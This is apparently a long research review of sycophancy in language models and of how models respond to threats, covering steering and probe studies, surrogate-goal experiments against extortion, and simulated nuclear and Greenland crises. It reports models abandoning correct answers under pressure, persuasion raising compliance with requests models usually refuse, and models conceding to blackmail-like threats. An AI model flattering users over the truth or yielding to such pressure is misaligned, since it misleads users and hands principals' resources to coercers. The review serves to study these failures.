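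If these agents are what they appear to be, their responses show that an agent can have either tendency without the other. The two tendencies could still share internal causes. The flatterable agent might use the same computation to work out what users and blackmailers want, and treat them differently only at a later step that blocks payments to blackmailers. The same round of training could also shape both tendencies, since a developer might reward agreement with users while penalising payments to blackmailers.

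The two traits could still vary together even if two such agents existed. Suppose a firm can choose from 100 models, of which 49 both flatter users and pay blackmailers, 49 do neither, and the other two are the agents just described. A sycophancy test would correctly predict how 98 of them respond to blackmail, so the firm would have good reason to use it. But a developer that trained one of the 49 flatterers to stop flattering could not assume that it would also stop paying blackmailers. The training might produce another agent that pays blackmailers but doesn't flatter users.

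## What approval-seeking in language models consists of

Sycophancy includes both repeating a user's false claims and calling every user brilliant. If a single tendency produces both, evidence about one is also evidence about the other, and it is reasonable to ask whether the tendency extends to threats. But if a model can have one without the other, even though both please the same user, either would be weak evidence of how it will respond when a supplier uses a threat to demand 100.

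### Separating agreement from praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for such a split in five open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. They compared three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim, for example that 18 − 12 is 5. In genuine agreement, it repeats a true claim. In sycophantic praise, it flatters the user whether or not the claim is true.

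Their conversations covered simple arithmetic and eight sets of factual statements, such as which country a city is in. They kept only the questions that a model answered reliably when no user had offered an opinion, so that ignorance would not explain a false answer. They had users introduce themselves as professors and then ask something very easy, so that the praise would be excessive.

To find a behaviour's "direction", the researchers start with written conversations, some in which the assistant's reply shows the behaviour and some in which it doesn't. They feed each conversation to the model and record the activations at the end of the reply, which form a long list of numbers at each layer. They average the lists for conversations that show the behaviour, average the lists for the rest, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference, w, is the direction. To test it,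 they multiply each number in the activations h from a new conversation by the corresponding number in w and add up the products. If w captures the behaviour, conversations that show it should get higher totals.

In the middle layers of Qwen3-30B, an example of sycophantic agreement scored higher than an example of genuine agreement more than 97% of the time. The two kinds of agreement had nearly the same direction in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). The cosine fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The model seems to represent first that a reply agrees with the user, and only in later layers whether the agreement is correct. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

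A direction that researchers can use to detect a behaviour may play no part in producing it. To test this, Vennemeyer and colleagues "steered" three of the models by adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model wrote its answer. If one mechanism produced all three behaviours, steering along any of the directions should change all of them. The table shows the change in the steered behaviour, in percentage points averaged over layers, with the largest change in either of the other two in brackets.

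| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The figures in the table are weaker evidence than they seem that sycophantic and genuine agreement have separate directions, because a single direction for agreement in general would produce the same pattern. Before steering, the models agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, because they knew the answers. Steering towards a general agreement direction would therefore increase sycophantic agreement but leave genuine agreement at its maximum. Steering away from it would reduce genuine agreement but leave sycophantic agreement near zero.

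Two further results count against a single direction. Steering still worked after the researchers removed from each direction everything it shared with the other two. They also tried questions about popular misconceptions, on which Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims 49.8% of the time, so the rate could rise or fall. Steering against sycophantic agreement cut that rate by 4.5 points and genuine agreement by only 0.2. The 4.5-point drop is much smaller than the effect in the table, although the steering was eight times as strong.

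The evidence that praise is separate comes from less natural material. The more realistic test sets contain no praise, so Vennemeyer and colleagues wrote the compliments themselves. They measured the effect of steering by having the model complete "you are" with an adjective.

Other researchers have successfully steered "sycophancy" with a single direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction computed from a mixture of behaviours overlaps with the direction for each, so steering with it can change several at once. Reducing agreement and praise together in this way therefore does not show that they have the same cause.

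### Facts and opinions

There may also be more than one kind of agreement. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared two ways a model can give in when a user objects. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a false claim and then accepts it. In opinion sycophancy, it takes a neutral position and then adopts the user's view as its own.

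In one study, researchers had a language model write the opening of each conversation, added one of ten stock objections, and let the model under study reply. A third model classified the replies as sycophantic or non-sycophantic, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its label on 88%. This design has an advantage over using prewritten replies, because the activations come from cases in which the model actually gave in or held out.

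Baez and colleagues then tested whether a classifier trained to recognise one kind of sycophancy from a model's activations could recognise the other. A score of 1 means perfect sorting and 0.5 means guessing. In Gemma-3-12B, a classifier trained on factual sycophancy scored 0.98 on new factual cases and 0.91 on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.91 and 0.61, so the classifier worked poorly on opinions.

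Steering gave the same contrast between Gemma and Llama. The directions for opinion and factual sycophancy had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Gemma, either direction could change the rate of either kind of sycophancy by more than 60 points. In Llama, the opinion direction could change the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, but the factual direction could change that rate by only 19.

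The two sets of conversations differed in content as well as in the kind of sycophancy, and Baez and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in content may explain some of the separation. But both models received the same openings, and the two kinds were far apart only in Llama. The number of sycophantic tendencies may therefore differ between models, so a finding that sycophancy and concession share a cause in one model would need to be replicated in others.

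The split in Llama also affected how far the researchers could reduce sycophancy. With one direction for sycophancy in general, they could reduce the factual kind to 11% and the opinion kind to 14% before the replies deteriorated too much. With a separate direction for each kind, they reached 9% and 7%.

### Warmth, approval and conflict avoidance

Jain and colleagues divide sycophancy by its apparent reason instead of its content. They hypothesize three modes: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They assembled each mode from traits in HEXACO, a standard model of human personality, and wrote a persona to match it. The approval-seeking mode combines flexibility and liveliness with low sincerity, and the conflict-avoiding mode combines flexibility and anxiety with low prudence. The experiment tested whether Gemma-2-9B represented these three modes differently, and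 whether some more specific predictions came true. Because the modes were chosen in advance, it could not show that sycophancy has three modes or rule out a fourth.

The researchers expected the neutral persona to be closest to the conflict-avoiding persona, followed by the warm persona and then the approval-seeking one. The activations matched that order. The researchers also expected moral pressure to be one of the things that brought out conflict avoidance, but it produced the least sycophancy in all three modes.

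Other results suggest that the modes are not equally well defined. When the researchers added a mode's eight main directions to the neutral model's activations, this reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for approval-seeking and 86% for warmth, but only 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the same directions from a model already playing the persona had less than 7% of the effect of disabling the whole layer. Adding the directions is therefore enough to bring out approval-seeking, but the model can still seek approval without them.

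The neutral model's activations most resembled conflict avoidance, but its replies most often resembled those of the approval-seeking persona (54%, compared with 21% for the conflict-avoiding persona).

Of the three modes, conflict avoidance most resembles conceding to a threat, because it is the only one defined by the bad consequences of refusing. The conflict-avoidant persona gives way without being convinced because it expects disapproval or a damaged relationship if it disagrees. Without that expectation it would have no reason to yield, just as an agent that pays the supplier only because of the threat would have no reason to pay if there were no threat. The warm persona yields because it values harmony, and the approval-seeking persona because it wants something from the other person.

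The resemblance is limited because, in conflict avoidance, nobody need have said they intend to impose a penalty, so there may be no threat. The penalty also has no assigned size or probability, so it is impossible to check whether the model yields more readily when it has more to lose. Finally, the persona's instructions include backing down under pressure, so the replies show only that Gemma can play a timid character.

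### How sycophancy looks to readers

Sycophancy seems more like a single trait to people who read the conversations. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people across three studies read an exchange between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on a list of statements. The eight statements kept in the final scale fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (which includes flattery) and excitement. Correlations between ratings on the three groups ranged from 0.27 to 0.62, and Rehani and colleagues conclude that the groups are facets of one underlying construct.

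That doesn't contradict the findings about activations, since separate mechanisms can tend to operate together. But the correlations may overstate how often they do. In the study that produced them, the researchers had instructed the chatbots either to be agreeable and flattering or to challenge the user. A chatbot with the first instruction would score high on both agreement and flattery even if the two had nothing else in common. A model given neither instruction might show a weaker connection.

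### When pleasing the user costs someone else

In most sycophancy tests, the answer affects only the user. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) used a test in which wrongly favouring the user makes a friend lose a bet. The user says they have bet the friend on a question of fact, reports what each of them said, and asks who wins. The user is right in half the bets, so an impartial judge would name the user as the winner 50% of the time.

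One study asked four models, now old, to judge who had won a bet between the user and a friend. It used 100 questions, each in versions that put the user's answer first or second and the correct answer first or second. Averaged over these versions, Gemini 2.5 named the user as the winner 56% of the time, GPT-4o 53%, Mistral Large 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43%. Claude gave the friend 17% of the bets that the user should have won, but gave the user only 3% of the bets that the friend should have won.

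Ben Natan and Tsur then removed the bet and had the user ask either "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?" The bias against the user disappeared in both Claude and Mistral. They call the earlier bias "moral remorse" and speculate that human raters had taught the models to be fair to third parties.

The result is suggestive, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the 20,000 prompts per model. The researchers asked each question 50 times with the models' randomness set to zero, so most repetitions would have produced the same answer. The real sample is closer to 400 cases, but the statistical tests treat all 20,000 as independent. GPT-4o's three-point lean could easily be chance. The order of the answers also mattered. Gemini agreed with a correct user 89% of the time when the user's answer came first and 99% when it came last.

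The researchers also did not vary the stakes. Unlike a plain question, a bet has two competing answers and a loser, and either difference might explain the change. The explanation based on cost would be more convincing if Claude had favoured the friend more strongly in a bet of 1,000 than in a bet of 1.

If that explanation is right, some models yield less when yielding harms somebody, which is part of what an agent needs to weigh a threat. In the rule that an agent should concede when p > c/h, the bet changes c, the loss from giving in, but doesn't involve h, the harm that would follow a refusal.

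### A weak hold on the truth or a strong push

A model may abandon a correct answer because it was barely confident in it or because the user's pressure had a large effect. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) measures these two factors separately. The researchers give a model a question with one true and one false answer and compute log P(true) − log P(false), where P is the model's probability for each answer. The value without pressure is the "truth margin". Pressure towards the false answer normally reduces this value, and the answer flips if the reduction is larger than the margin.

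Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 80%, which is a log-odds margin of about 1.4. If pressure lowers the margin by 1, the probability falls to 60% and the model keeps its answer, but if pressure lowers it by 2, the probability falls to 35% and the answer changes. A model that started at 99% would have a margin of 4.6, and lowering that by 2 would still leave the probability at 93%. The second model would therefore seem less sycophantic on a test that counts only changed answers, even though the same pressure lowered both margins by 2.

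De Marez and colleagues applied 13 kinds of social framing to 56 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using only questions that the model could answer correctly. The table shows how often the models changed their answers when the framing endorsed the false answer.

| Who or what supports the false answer | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| An expert | 55% |
| A user who is very sure | 47% |
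| A random person | 46% |
| A bribe for giving it | 33% |
| Majority opinion | 21% |
| A user who is very unsure | 17% |

The remaining framings include some in which the user is moderately sure or unsure, and five that support neither answer, such as one in which the user only mentions being a professor. Those five flipped fewer than 1% of answers, so the models were responding to a claim about the answer and not just to the user's status.

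The researchers also compared base models, which are trained only to continue text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. On the same questions, the further training reduced flips from 23.3% to 16.3%. Nearly all of that reduction came from larger truth margins. The instruction-trained models were not detectably harder to push, relative to how widely each model's margins varied. Among models below about 7 billion parameters, the instruction-trained version was sometimes more sycophantic than the base model.

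This matters for case B because the supplier can admit that the firm owes nothing and still demand the 100. The agent's confidence that the firm owes nothing then doesn't help it resist. Only the other component, how far pressure moves a model, seems like it might carry over to threats. A new model could therefore get a better sycophancy score just by knowing more, without being any better at resisting the supplier.

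The bribe framing is closest to case B because it attaches a material consequence to the answer. The further training also had the least effect on it. Training reduced flips by 9.1 points when a user stated a belief and by 6.3 when an expert, another person or a majority supported the false answer, but by only 0.7 with a bribe, which is indistinguishable from no change.

### How much friendly influence changes

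Models can also yield by doing something they would otherwise refuse to do. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (*PNAS*, 2026), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues measured this in three more recent models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They tested seven principles of persuasion from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the study. For each principle, they wrote a message that used it and a control message of similar length and tone that didn't. Both messages made the same kind of request, which the models often refuse.

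Over 126,000 conversations, compliance rose from 35.3% with the control messages to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. All three models complied more under every principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and principle. In an earlier study of 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that doesn't reason before answering, compliance rose from 33.4% to 72.1%. The newer models do reason, and their reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them, but persuasion still increased their compliance.

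Liking is the principle most relevant to approval. In this study, it meant praising the model before making the request, and it raised compliance from 19% to 26%, one of the two smallest effects. Unity, an appeal to a shared identity such as a family tie, raised compliance from 23% to 45%. Commitment, which starts with a milder request that the model grants, raised compliance from 47% to 83%.

Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each one. The results therefore don't establish that models respond only weakly to compliments and strongly to appeals to consistency. Compliance with the control messages ranged from 19% to 57%, even though none of them used the principle under test. That spread is more than five times the effect of praise, so a different compliment might well have produced a different result.

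Even a small effect can make flattery worthwhile. If praise made the agent 7 percentage points more likely to pay the 100 in case B, the supplier would gain 7 on average from a compliment that cost it 1. However, Meincke and colleagues studied requests for information, not money, so a purchasing agent may respond quite differently.

### What refusing costs in these tests

None of the experiments announces a penalty of a definite size and likelihood for refusing. The table shows how close each comes. (It leaves out Rehani and colleagues, who measured readers' impressions and did not put a model under pressure.)

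| Study | Pressure on the model | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | The user states a false claim | None |
| Baez and colleagues | The user objects to the model's answer | None |
| Jain and colleagues | Eight kinds of social pressure | A social cost of unstated size, in at least two of the eight |
| Ben Natan and Tsur | The user has a bet on the answer | The user loses the bet, but the model loses nothing |
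| De Marez and colleagues | Claims, endorsements and a bribe | A missed reward, with the bribe only |
| Meincke and colleagues | Seven principles of persuasion | None |

In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, flattery produced more sycophancy than either "social consequences" or "conflict risk", the two kinds of pressure that clearly involve a bad outcome. The scoring made this result more likely, because one of the six features in the sycophancy score was complimentary language in the reply, and a reply to a compliment is likely to contain one. The result therefore may not show that models yield more to praise than to the prospect of a bad outcome.

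The bribe is an offer because a model that refuses it is no worse off than if nobody had made it. A tester could turn it into a threat by replacing the reward for the false answer with an equal penalty for the true one. If the tester kept the same questions and the same measure of how far the answer moved, the result would show whether a model that resists a confident user also resists a threat.

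## How language models respond to threats

To measure how readily a model concedes to threats, a tester would ask it for something it would otherwise refuse, threaten a penalty for refusing, and vary the size and likelihood of that penalty. Researchers have threatened language models in several ways, but usually to study something else, such as how to protect an agent from extortion or how leaders might behave in a nuclear crisis.

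Oesterheld and colleagues ran the experiment closest to case B. They wanted to limit the damage when an agent refuses a threat and the threatener carries it out.

### Surrogate goals

If the supplier in case B has committed itself and the agent refuses, the supplier spends 25 and the firm loses 400. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent so that others will threaten something harmless instead. The firm could tell its agent to consider it exactly as bad for the supplier to burn 25 of its own money as to spend 25 on damaging claims. The supplier could then demand 100 and threaten to burn the 25. The agent would be as likely to pay as before, so the supplier would be no worse off making this threat instead. If the agent refused and the supplier went ahead, the supplier would still lose 25, but the firm would lose nothing.

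A surrogate goal removes only the harm that follows a refusal. The agent may still hand over the firm's 100.

The agent has to take both threats equally seriously. If it worried less about the threat to burn money, the supplier would go back to threatening the firm's reputation. But if the two threats work equally well, the supplier has no reason to switch to threatening to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a principal could break the tie by making its agent slightly less willing to concede to threats against what the principal really cares about. However, some threateners will never notice the surrogate goal, and the agent would then respond to their threats in a way its principal wouldn't want.

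The threatener also has to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. Unlike a commitment never to pay, the surrogate goal leaves the supplier no worse off, so the supplier has no reason to fight it. The firm also doesn't have to estimate how likely a threat is, as it would if it offered suppliers a fixed sum to leave it alone.

### Three versions of each threat

To find out whether a model has adopted a surrogate goal, a tester has to compare its response to a threat of burning money with its response to an ordinary threat. Oesterheld and colleagues built a set of 101 scenarios for this. GPT-4 drafted the scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one, which is very similar to case B, a fraudulent company wants David, a restaurant owner, to pay for a listing in its directory. When he declines, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about his business.

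Each scenario has three versions: an ordinary threat that would harm the target, a surrogate threat in which the threatener says it will burn its own money, and a pointless threat. The table shows the versions of an example that the researchers gave GPT-4 to imitate, in which an airline demands that an airport cut its landing fees by $30,000.

| Version | What the airline says it will do | Cost to the airline | Loss to the airport |
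|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cancel a profitable route | $100,000 | $6.5 million a year |
| Surrogate | Burn its own money | $100,000 | None |
| Pointless | Cut up a large number of pineapples | $100,000 | None |

Under the critical-risk rule, the airport should give in to the ordinary threat if it thinks the airline is more than about 0.5% likely to cancel the route. It should refuse the pointless threat even if it is certain that the airline will cut up the pineapples, because preventing a harmless event is not worth $30,000. The same goes for the surrogate threat, unless the airport's agent has the surrogate goal.

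At the end of each scenario, the researchers asked the model what the threatened person should do, and the model recommended either giving in or ignoring the demand. The experiment therefore measures the model's advice. A model that advises David to pay might not pay on his behalf if it controlled his bank account.

The researchers collected 20 answers per scenario. When a model declined to answer, they asked again, and they dropped any scenario where they couldn't get 20 answers. Twenty is enough for a rough estimate, but a model that recommends giving in 10% of the time would still recommend refusing in all 20 answers about one time in eight.

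### What the models did at first

In preliminary experiments, Oesterheld and colleagues noticed that some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. They also noticed that models sometimes gave in to pointless threats, and that even strong models often gave in to these as much as to ordinary ones.

An agent that weighs the costs of each threat would probably show neither pattern. An airport that never gives in would lose $6.5 million a year to save $30,000. Refusing every threat might still be a good policy if it deterred later ones, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the strategy is reasonable. Giving in to pointless threats is harder to defend. The demand and the threatener's cost are the same as in the ordinary version, so a model that gives in equally often seems to ignore how much harm a refusal would bring. This matches the earlier table's prediction for an agent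 that yields to insistence.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest another explanation in a footnote. During pretraining, before any preference training, a model learns to predict a huge amount of existing text, which probably contains very few truly pointless threats. Suppose a character demands $100 and threatens to bake nine loaves of extremely salty bread if he isn't paid. Most readers would guess that the other character has some reason to dread the bread, since otherwise the threat would make no sense. A model's prediction that the other character pays is therefore a fairly reasonable guess about how the story continues.

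If this is right, the model gives in because it infers a harm that the scenario doesn't mention, so its fault is overestimating the harm rather than ignoring it. The researchers offer this only as a probable explanation, but it would be easy to test by adding a sentence to the scenario saying that the target does not care about the bread and has nothing to lose if the threatener bakes it. The model should then stop giving in if it had inferred a hidden harm, but not if it was yielding to insistence.

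Approval-seeking is a less likely cause. In the final instructions, the user asking for advice is the target of the threat and would have to pay. A model that answers to please its user has no obvious reason to recommend giving $30,000 to an airline. It might do so if it tends to please whoever is making demands in the text, but that tendency is broader than sycophancy towards users.

These observations are suggestive, but they come from trial runs and don't include rates or the names of the models that showed each pattern. They can't show how common either pattern is, or whether the models that never gave in to threats were also less sycophantic.

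### Telling the models when to give in

Both patterns were a problem for the researchers because a model that always refuses or always gives in treats ordinary and surrogate threats alike, even if it has no surrogate goal. They therefore wrote instructions to make the models' answers more varied and to stop the models from giving in to pointless threats.

The final instructions tell the model to maximise expected utility for its user, never to give in to a threat that is harmless, silly or not credible, and always to give in to a highly effective one. In their examples, a company should pay a hacker $10,000 if he credibly threatens to publish its customers' data, but a car salesman should not give a $10,000 discount to avoid a bad review.

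The rates of concession in the main experiments therefore show how well the models applied these instructions, not what they would have done without them. The instructions are close to the critical-risk rule, because a model following them weighs the loss from giving in against the severity and likelihood of the threatened harm. A model that followed them perfectly would look like an agent that minimises expected loss, even if it had given in to every pineapple threat in the trial runs. The instructions also don't cover later demands, so they describe a sensible response to a single encounter and leave out the precedent effect.

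The scenarios could support a better test of concession than the one the researchers needed. They labelled the scenarios that give evidence of the threatener's credibility and those in which the target's response will affect later dealings. The amounts of money are adjustable, so a tester could raise the harm while holding everything else fixed. But the reported results don't use the adjustable amounts, and the main comparisons pool the credible and repeated threats with the rest. Harm, probability and future demands differ between scenarios, but so does the rest of the story. The only controlled comparison is between versions of the same scenario with and without the harm.

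The models tested are also old. The paper appeared in April 2026, but GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus date from 2023 and 2024.

### Can a model learn a surrogate goal?

Oesterheld and colleagues tried four ways of giving these models a surrogate goal. The simplest was to explain the idea in the prompt and ask the model to follow it. Another used three separate prompts. In the first, the model decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites the scenario in the second prompt, replacing the threat with an equally expensive ordinary one, and responds to the rewritten scenario in the third. The researchers kept the prompts separate because a model that sees the threat is only to burn money might be less inclined to give in, since it knows that nobody will be hurt. A variant used a model with extra training in the rewriting step.

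The last method was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on responses to about two-thirds of the scenarios and tested it on the rest.

Fine-tuning brought the model's response to surrogate threats closest to its usual response to ordinary ones. The three-prompt method did almost as well, although GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats and completed only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The simple prompt did much worse.

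The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects when tested on 1,216 other scenarios, in which people could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. It changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuned model. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned before answering, and by more than 10 when it didn't.

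The fine-tuned model's response to ordinary threats barely changed, and in general it became no more likely to give in to pointless ones. Developers can therefore change how a model responds to one kind of threat and leave its responses to other kinds mostly unchanged. But the training included all three kinds of threat, partly to prevent side effects, so the result doesn't show how a model would respond to a kind that the training left out.

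### Threats about test answers

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better if people threaten them. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, tested this idea on five models. They asked 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, repeating each question 25 times with each version of the prompt.

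Some versions of the prompt warned the model that if it got the answer wrong, the user would punch it, report it to human resources or kick a puppy. Another included an email saying that the model would have to be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. Others promised a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars.

None of these prompts had a meaningful overall effect on accuracy. The email sharply lowered the scores of two Gemini models on the engineering questions, but only because they responded to the email instead of answering the questions. A prompt that promised a billion dollars and mentioned a mother's cancer treatment raised one model's engineering score by almost 10 points, which Meincke and colleagues regard as a quirk of that model.

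They also found that a prompt could raise accuracy on a single question by as much as 36 percentage points or lower it by as much as 35. Some of these swings may be due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 answers will differ by at least 36 points about once in 60 comparisons, and the experiment allowed thousands of such comparisons.

The result is good evidence against a popular trick for getting better answers. It is hardly evidence about concession, because the user demands something the model was already trying to provide, unlike the 100 that the purchasing agent would rather keep. If the model can't answer a chemistry question, giving in won't help, and if it can, it has no reason to hold the answer back.

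Most of the threats were empty. Nobody can punch a language model, and a complaint to human resources has no consequences for it, so neither threat gave a model a reason to comply. A model might take into account the harm in a threat to kick a puppy, and shutdown might interfere with its objectives. But a model that answered as well as it could in every condition would show no effect from any of these threats, even if it always gave in to blackmail.

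Meincke and colleagues varied the kind of harm they threatened but not its probability, and they didn't tell the model that its answer would affect later demands. A better version of the test would threaten a model with harm unless it gave a wrong answer to a question it normally answers correctly.

### An instruction always to answer

A larger experiment from 2026 comes closer to this, because it combined threats with a demand that a model might have good reason to refuse. A single researcher collected 67,221 scored responses from 11 models. In many tasks, the right response was to say that the question had no answer, ask what it meant, or point out a mistake. Some prompts threatened the model's survival. Some also told it to choose one of the lettered answers and not to refuse or claim that it lacked information.

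The accuracy of eight models fell by between 12 and 30 percentage points when the prompt contained both the threat and the instruction. The same eight models also became less accurate when the researcher kept the instruction but replaced the threat with a harmless message about a quality audit. The threat alone made almost no difference. The researcher concluded that the instruction caused the drop, and that the threat was neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

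The design doesn't fully support this conclusion. The prompts with a threat but no instruction also asked the model to show its reasoning, whereas the prompts with both a threat and an instruction did not. Reasoning before answering may have protected the models from the threat. To rule that out, the researcher would need to test the threat without the instruction or the request for reasoning.

The conclusion also leaves out a more useful comparison, between the instruction alone and the same instruction with a threat. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell by 9 points with the instruction alone and by 30 with the threat added. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 27 points with the instruction alone, but by only 16 with the threat. The threat seems to have made DeepSeek much more compliant and Gemini less so. Because the harmless message also differed from the threats in its wording, these differences can't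 confidently be attributed to the threat, but they are too large to support the view that threats don't matter.

Accuracy is also an awkward measure of yielding in this experiment. A model that chooses a letter for an unanswerable question scores lower even though it is following the instruction. The instruction resembles one that a developer might give a customer-service assistant, so a model that follows it may be obeying a principal rather than conceding to an opponent. The experiment compared threats with no threat, but it did not raise the harm or its probability in steps or test whether models took later demands into account.

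### Threats in simulated crises

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, found that threats generally influenced other AI agents less than persuasion did, and that agents that refused after a threat usually pointed it out and disregarded it.

Models have been even less willing to concede when playing the leaders of rival states. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither player saw the other's choice until both had chosen. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

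Eight of the options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model selected any of them in about 650 choices. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which accounted for 7% of choices. Models de-escalated only by using less force.

Payne also found that opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those that involved using tactical nuclear weapons or went further. The actions included displays of force and actual strikes as well as threats, so these figures don't give the success rate of threats alone. It would also help to know how often players de-escalated when their opponent had taken no nuclear action, to judge whether nuclear actions made de-escalation more or less likely.

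Payne suggests two explanations for the lack of concessions. Training may have made it easier for models to learn to escalate than to capitulate, or the models may have reasoned that any concession would ruin their reputation. Some of their written reasoning supports the second explanation. In one game, Claude appealed to the precedent effect, explaining a massive escalation by saying that if it backed down, rivals everywhere would see that pressure worked. But the game's setup encouraged this reasoning, since Claude was playing a declining power and some scenarios included a warning that a country that backed down could lose its allies. A model may also refuse to surrender because it is playing a determined leader, and may behave quite differently as a purchasing agent.

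A model can show restraint without making concessions, as GPT-5.2 did. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other two models. When it played against a copy of itself in one scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling for 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing territory. The losing side never offered a concession either. Payne suspects that preference training made GPT-5.2 avoid escalation, but acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. If so, the training produced a model that was reluctant to fight back but also unwilling to surrender.

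The model escalated further when the scenario had a deadline. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. This would make sense if the deadline turned a gradual loss into certain defeat, giving the model less reason to hold back. However, the scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in other details, so Payne can't isolate the deadlines' effect.

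The effect of credibility is just as hard to isolate, because the players rated each other's credibility and Payne did not set it. Two copies of Claude that rated each other highly credible reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn and finished their game in seven. Payne takes this to suggest that believing the other side's threats can speed up a conflict. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other highly credible, and their game lasted 40 turns. Each pair played only one game, so the difference may come from the models or the scenario. The stakes and the danger of encouraging later challenges also varied among Payne's seven scenarios, but neither changed without other factors changing too.

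In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games about American attempts to acquire Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 1.9% of the games that passed the researchers' checks, and only three models ever reached that outcome.

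These figures suggest that coercion tends to provoke resistance, but they don't measure resistance directly. The models played both the United States, which was the coercing country, and its targets, so some of the extra escalation may have come from the United States pushing harder. A peaceful acquisition may not be a concession either, since Denmark could agree to a deal it found attractive. Adl and Williams's finding that coercive framing halved the chance of a peaceful outcome is more informative, because it compares games with and without the pressure. But the framing changes the whole description of the crisis at once, so a player might be responding to greater expected harm, a greater chance of an attack, or the suggestion that this is a story about conflict.

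Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation in the English-language games back to nearly its normal level. The models therefore responded to how the prompt described the dispute, even though the territory at stake was the same. To test whether they also responded to the threat itself, a tester would have to keep the description fixed and change only what Denmark would lose by refusing, how likely the United States was to act, or whether it would make another demand later.

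## Whether training on agreement teaches concession to threats

An agent with no training on threats has to draw on other things it has learned when a supplier threatens it. One possible source is the training that made it agreeable. The argument is that preference training rewards a model for yielding to users, that the model learns from this a broad tendency to yield and not only a tendency to please, and that this broad tendency governs how it responds when a counterpart threatens it. The evidence for each step is weaker than for the one before.

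### What raters reward

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them, and that models without preference training did so about as often as models with it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined human raters' choices between pairs of answers. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred, although they also favoured truthful answers.

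Users also prefer replies that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a quarrel and read an AI's reply, and had another 800 discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both experiments, people rated replies that took their side about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on such ratings would reward it for taking the user's side.

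The reward for agreement may be smaller in real training data. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how agreeable the answers were in three public collections of human preferences. They counted how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a collection from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in public votes on the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. In all three, the most common result was a tie.

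Much of the gap also came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When users made unjustified claims about morals or relationships, the three collections differed. Raters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and the crowdworkers by 3.4, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A model's tendency to yield may therefore depend on whose ratings it is trained on.

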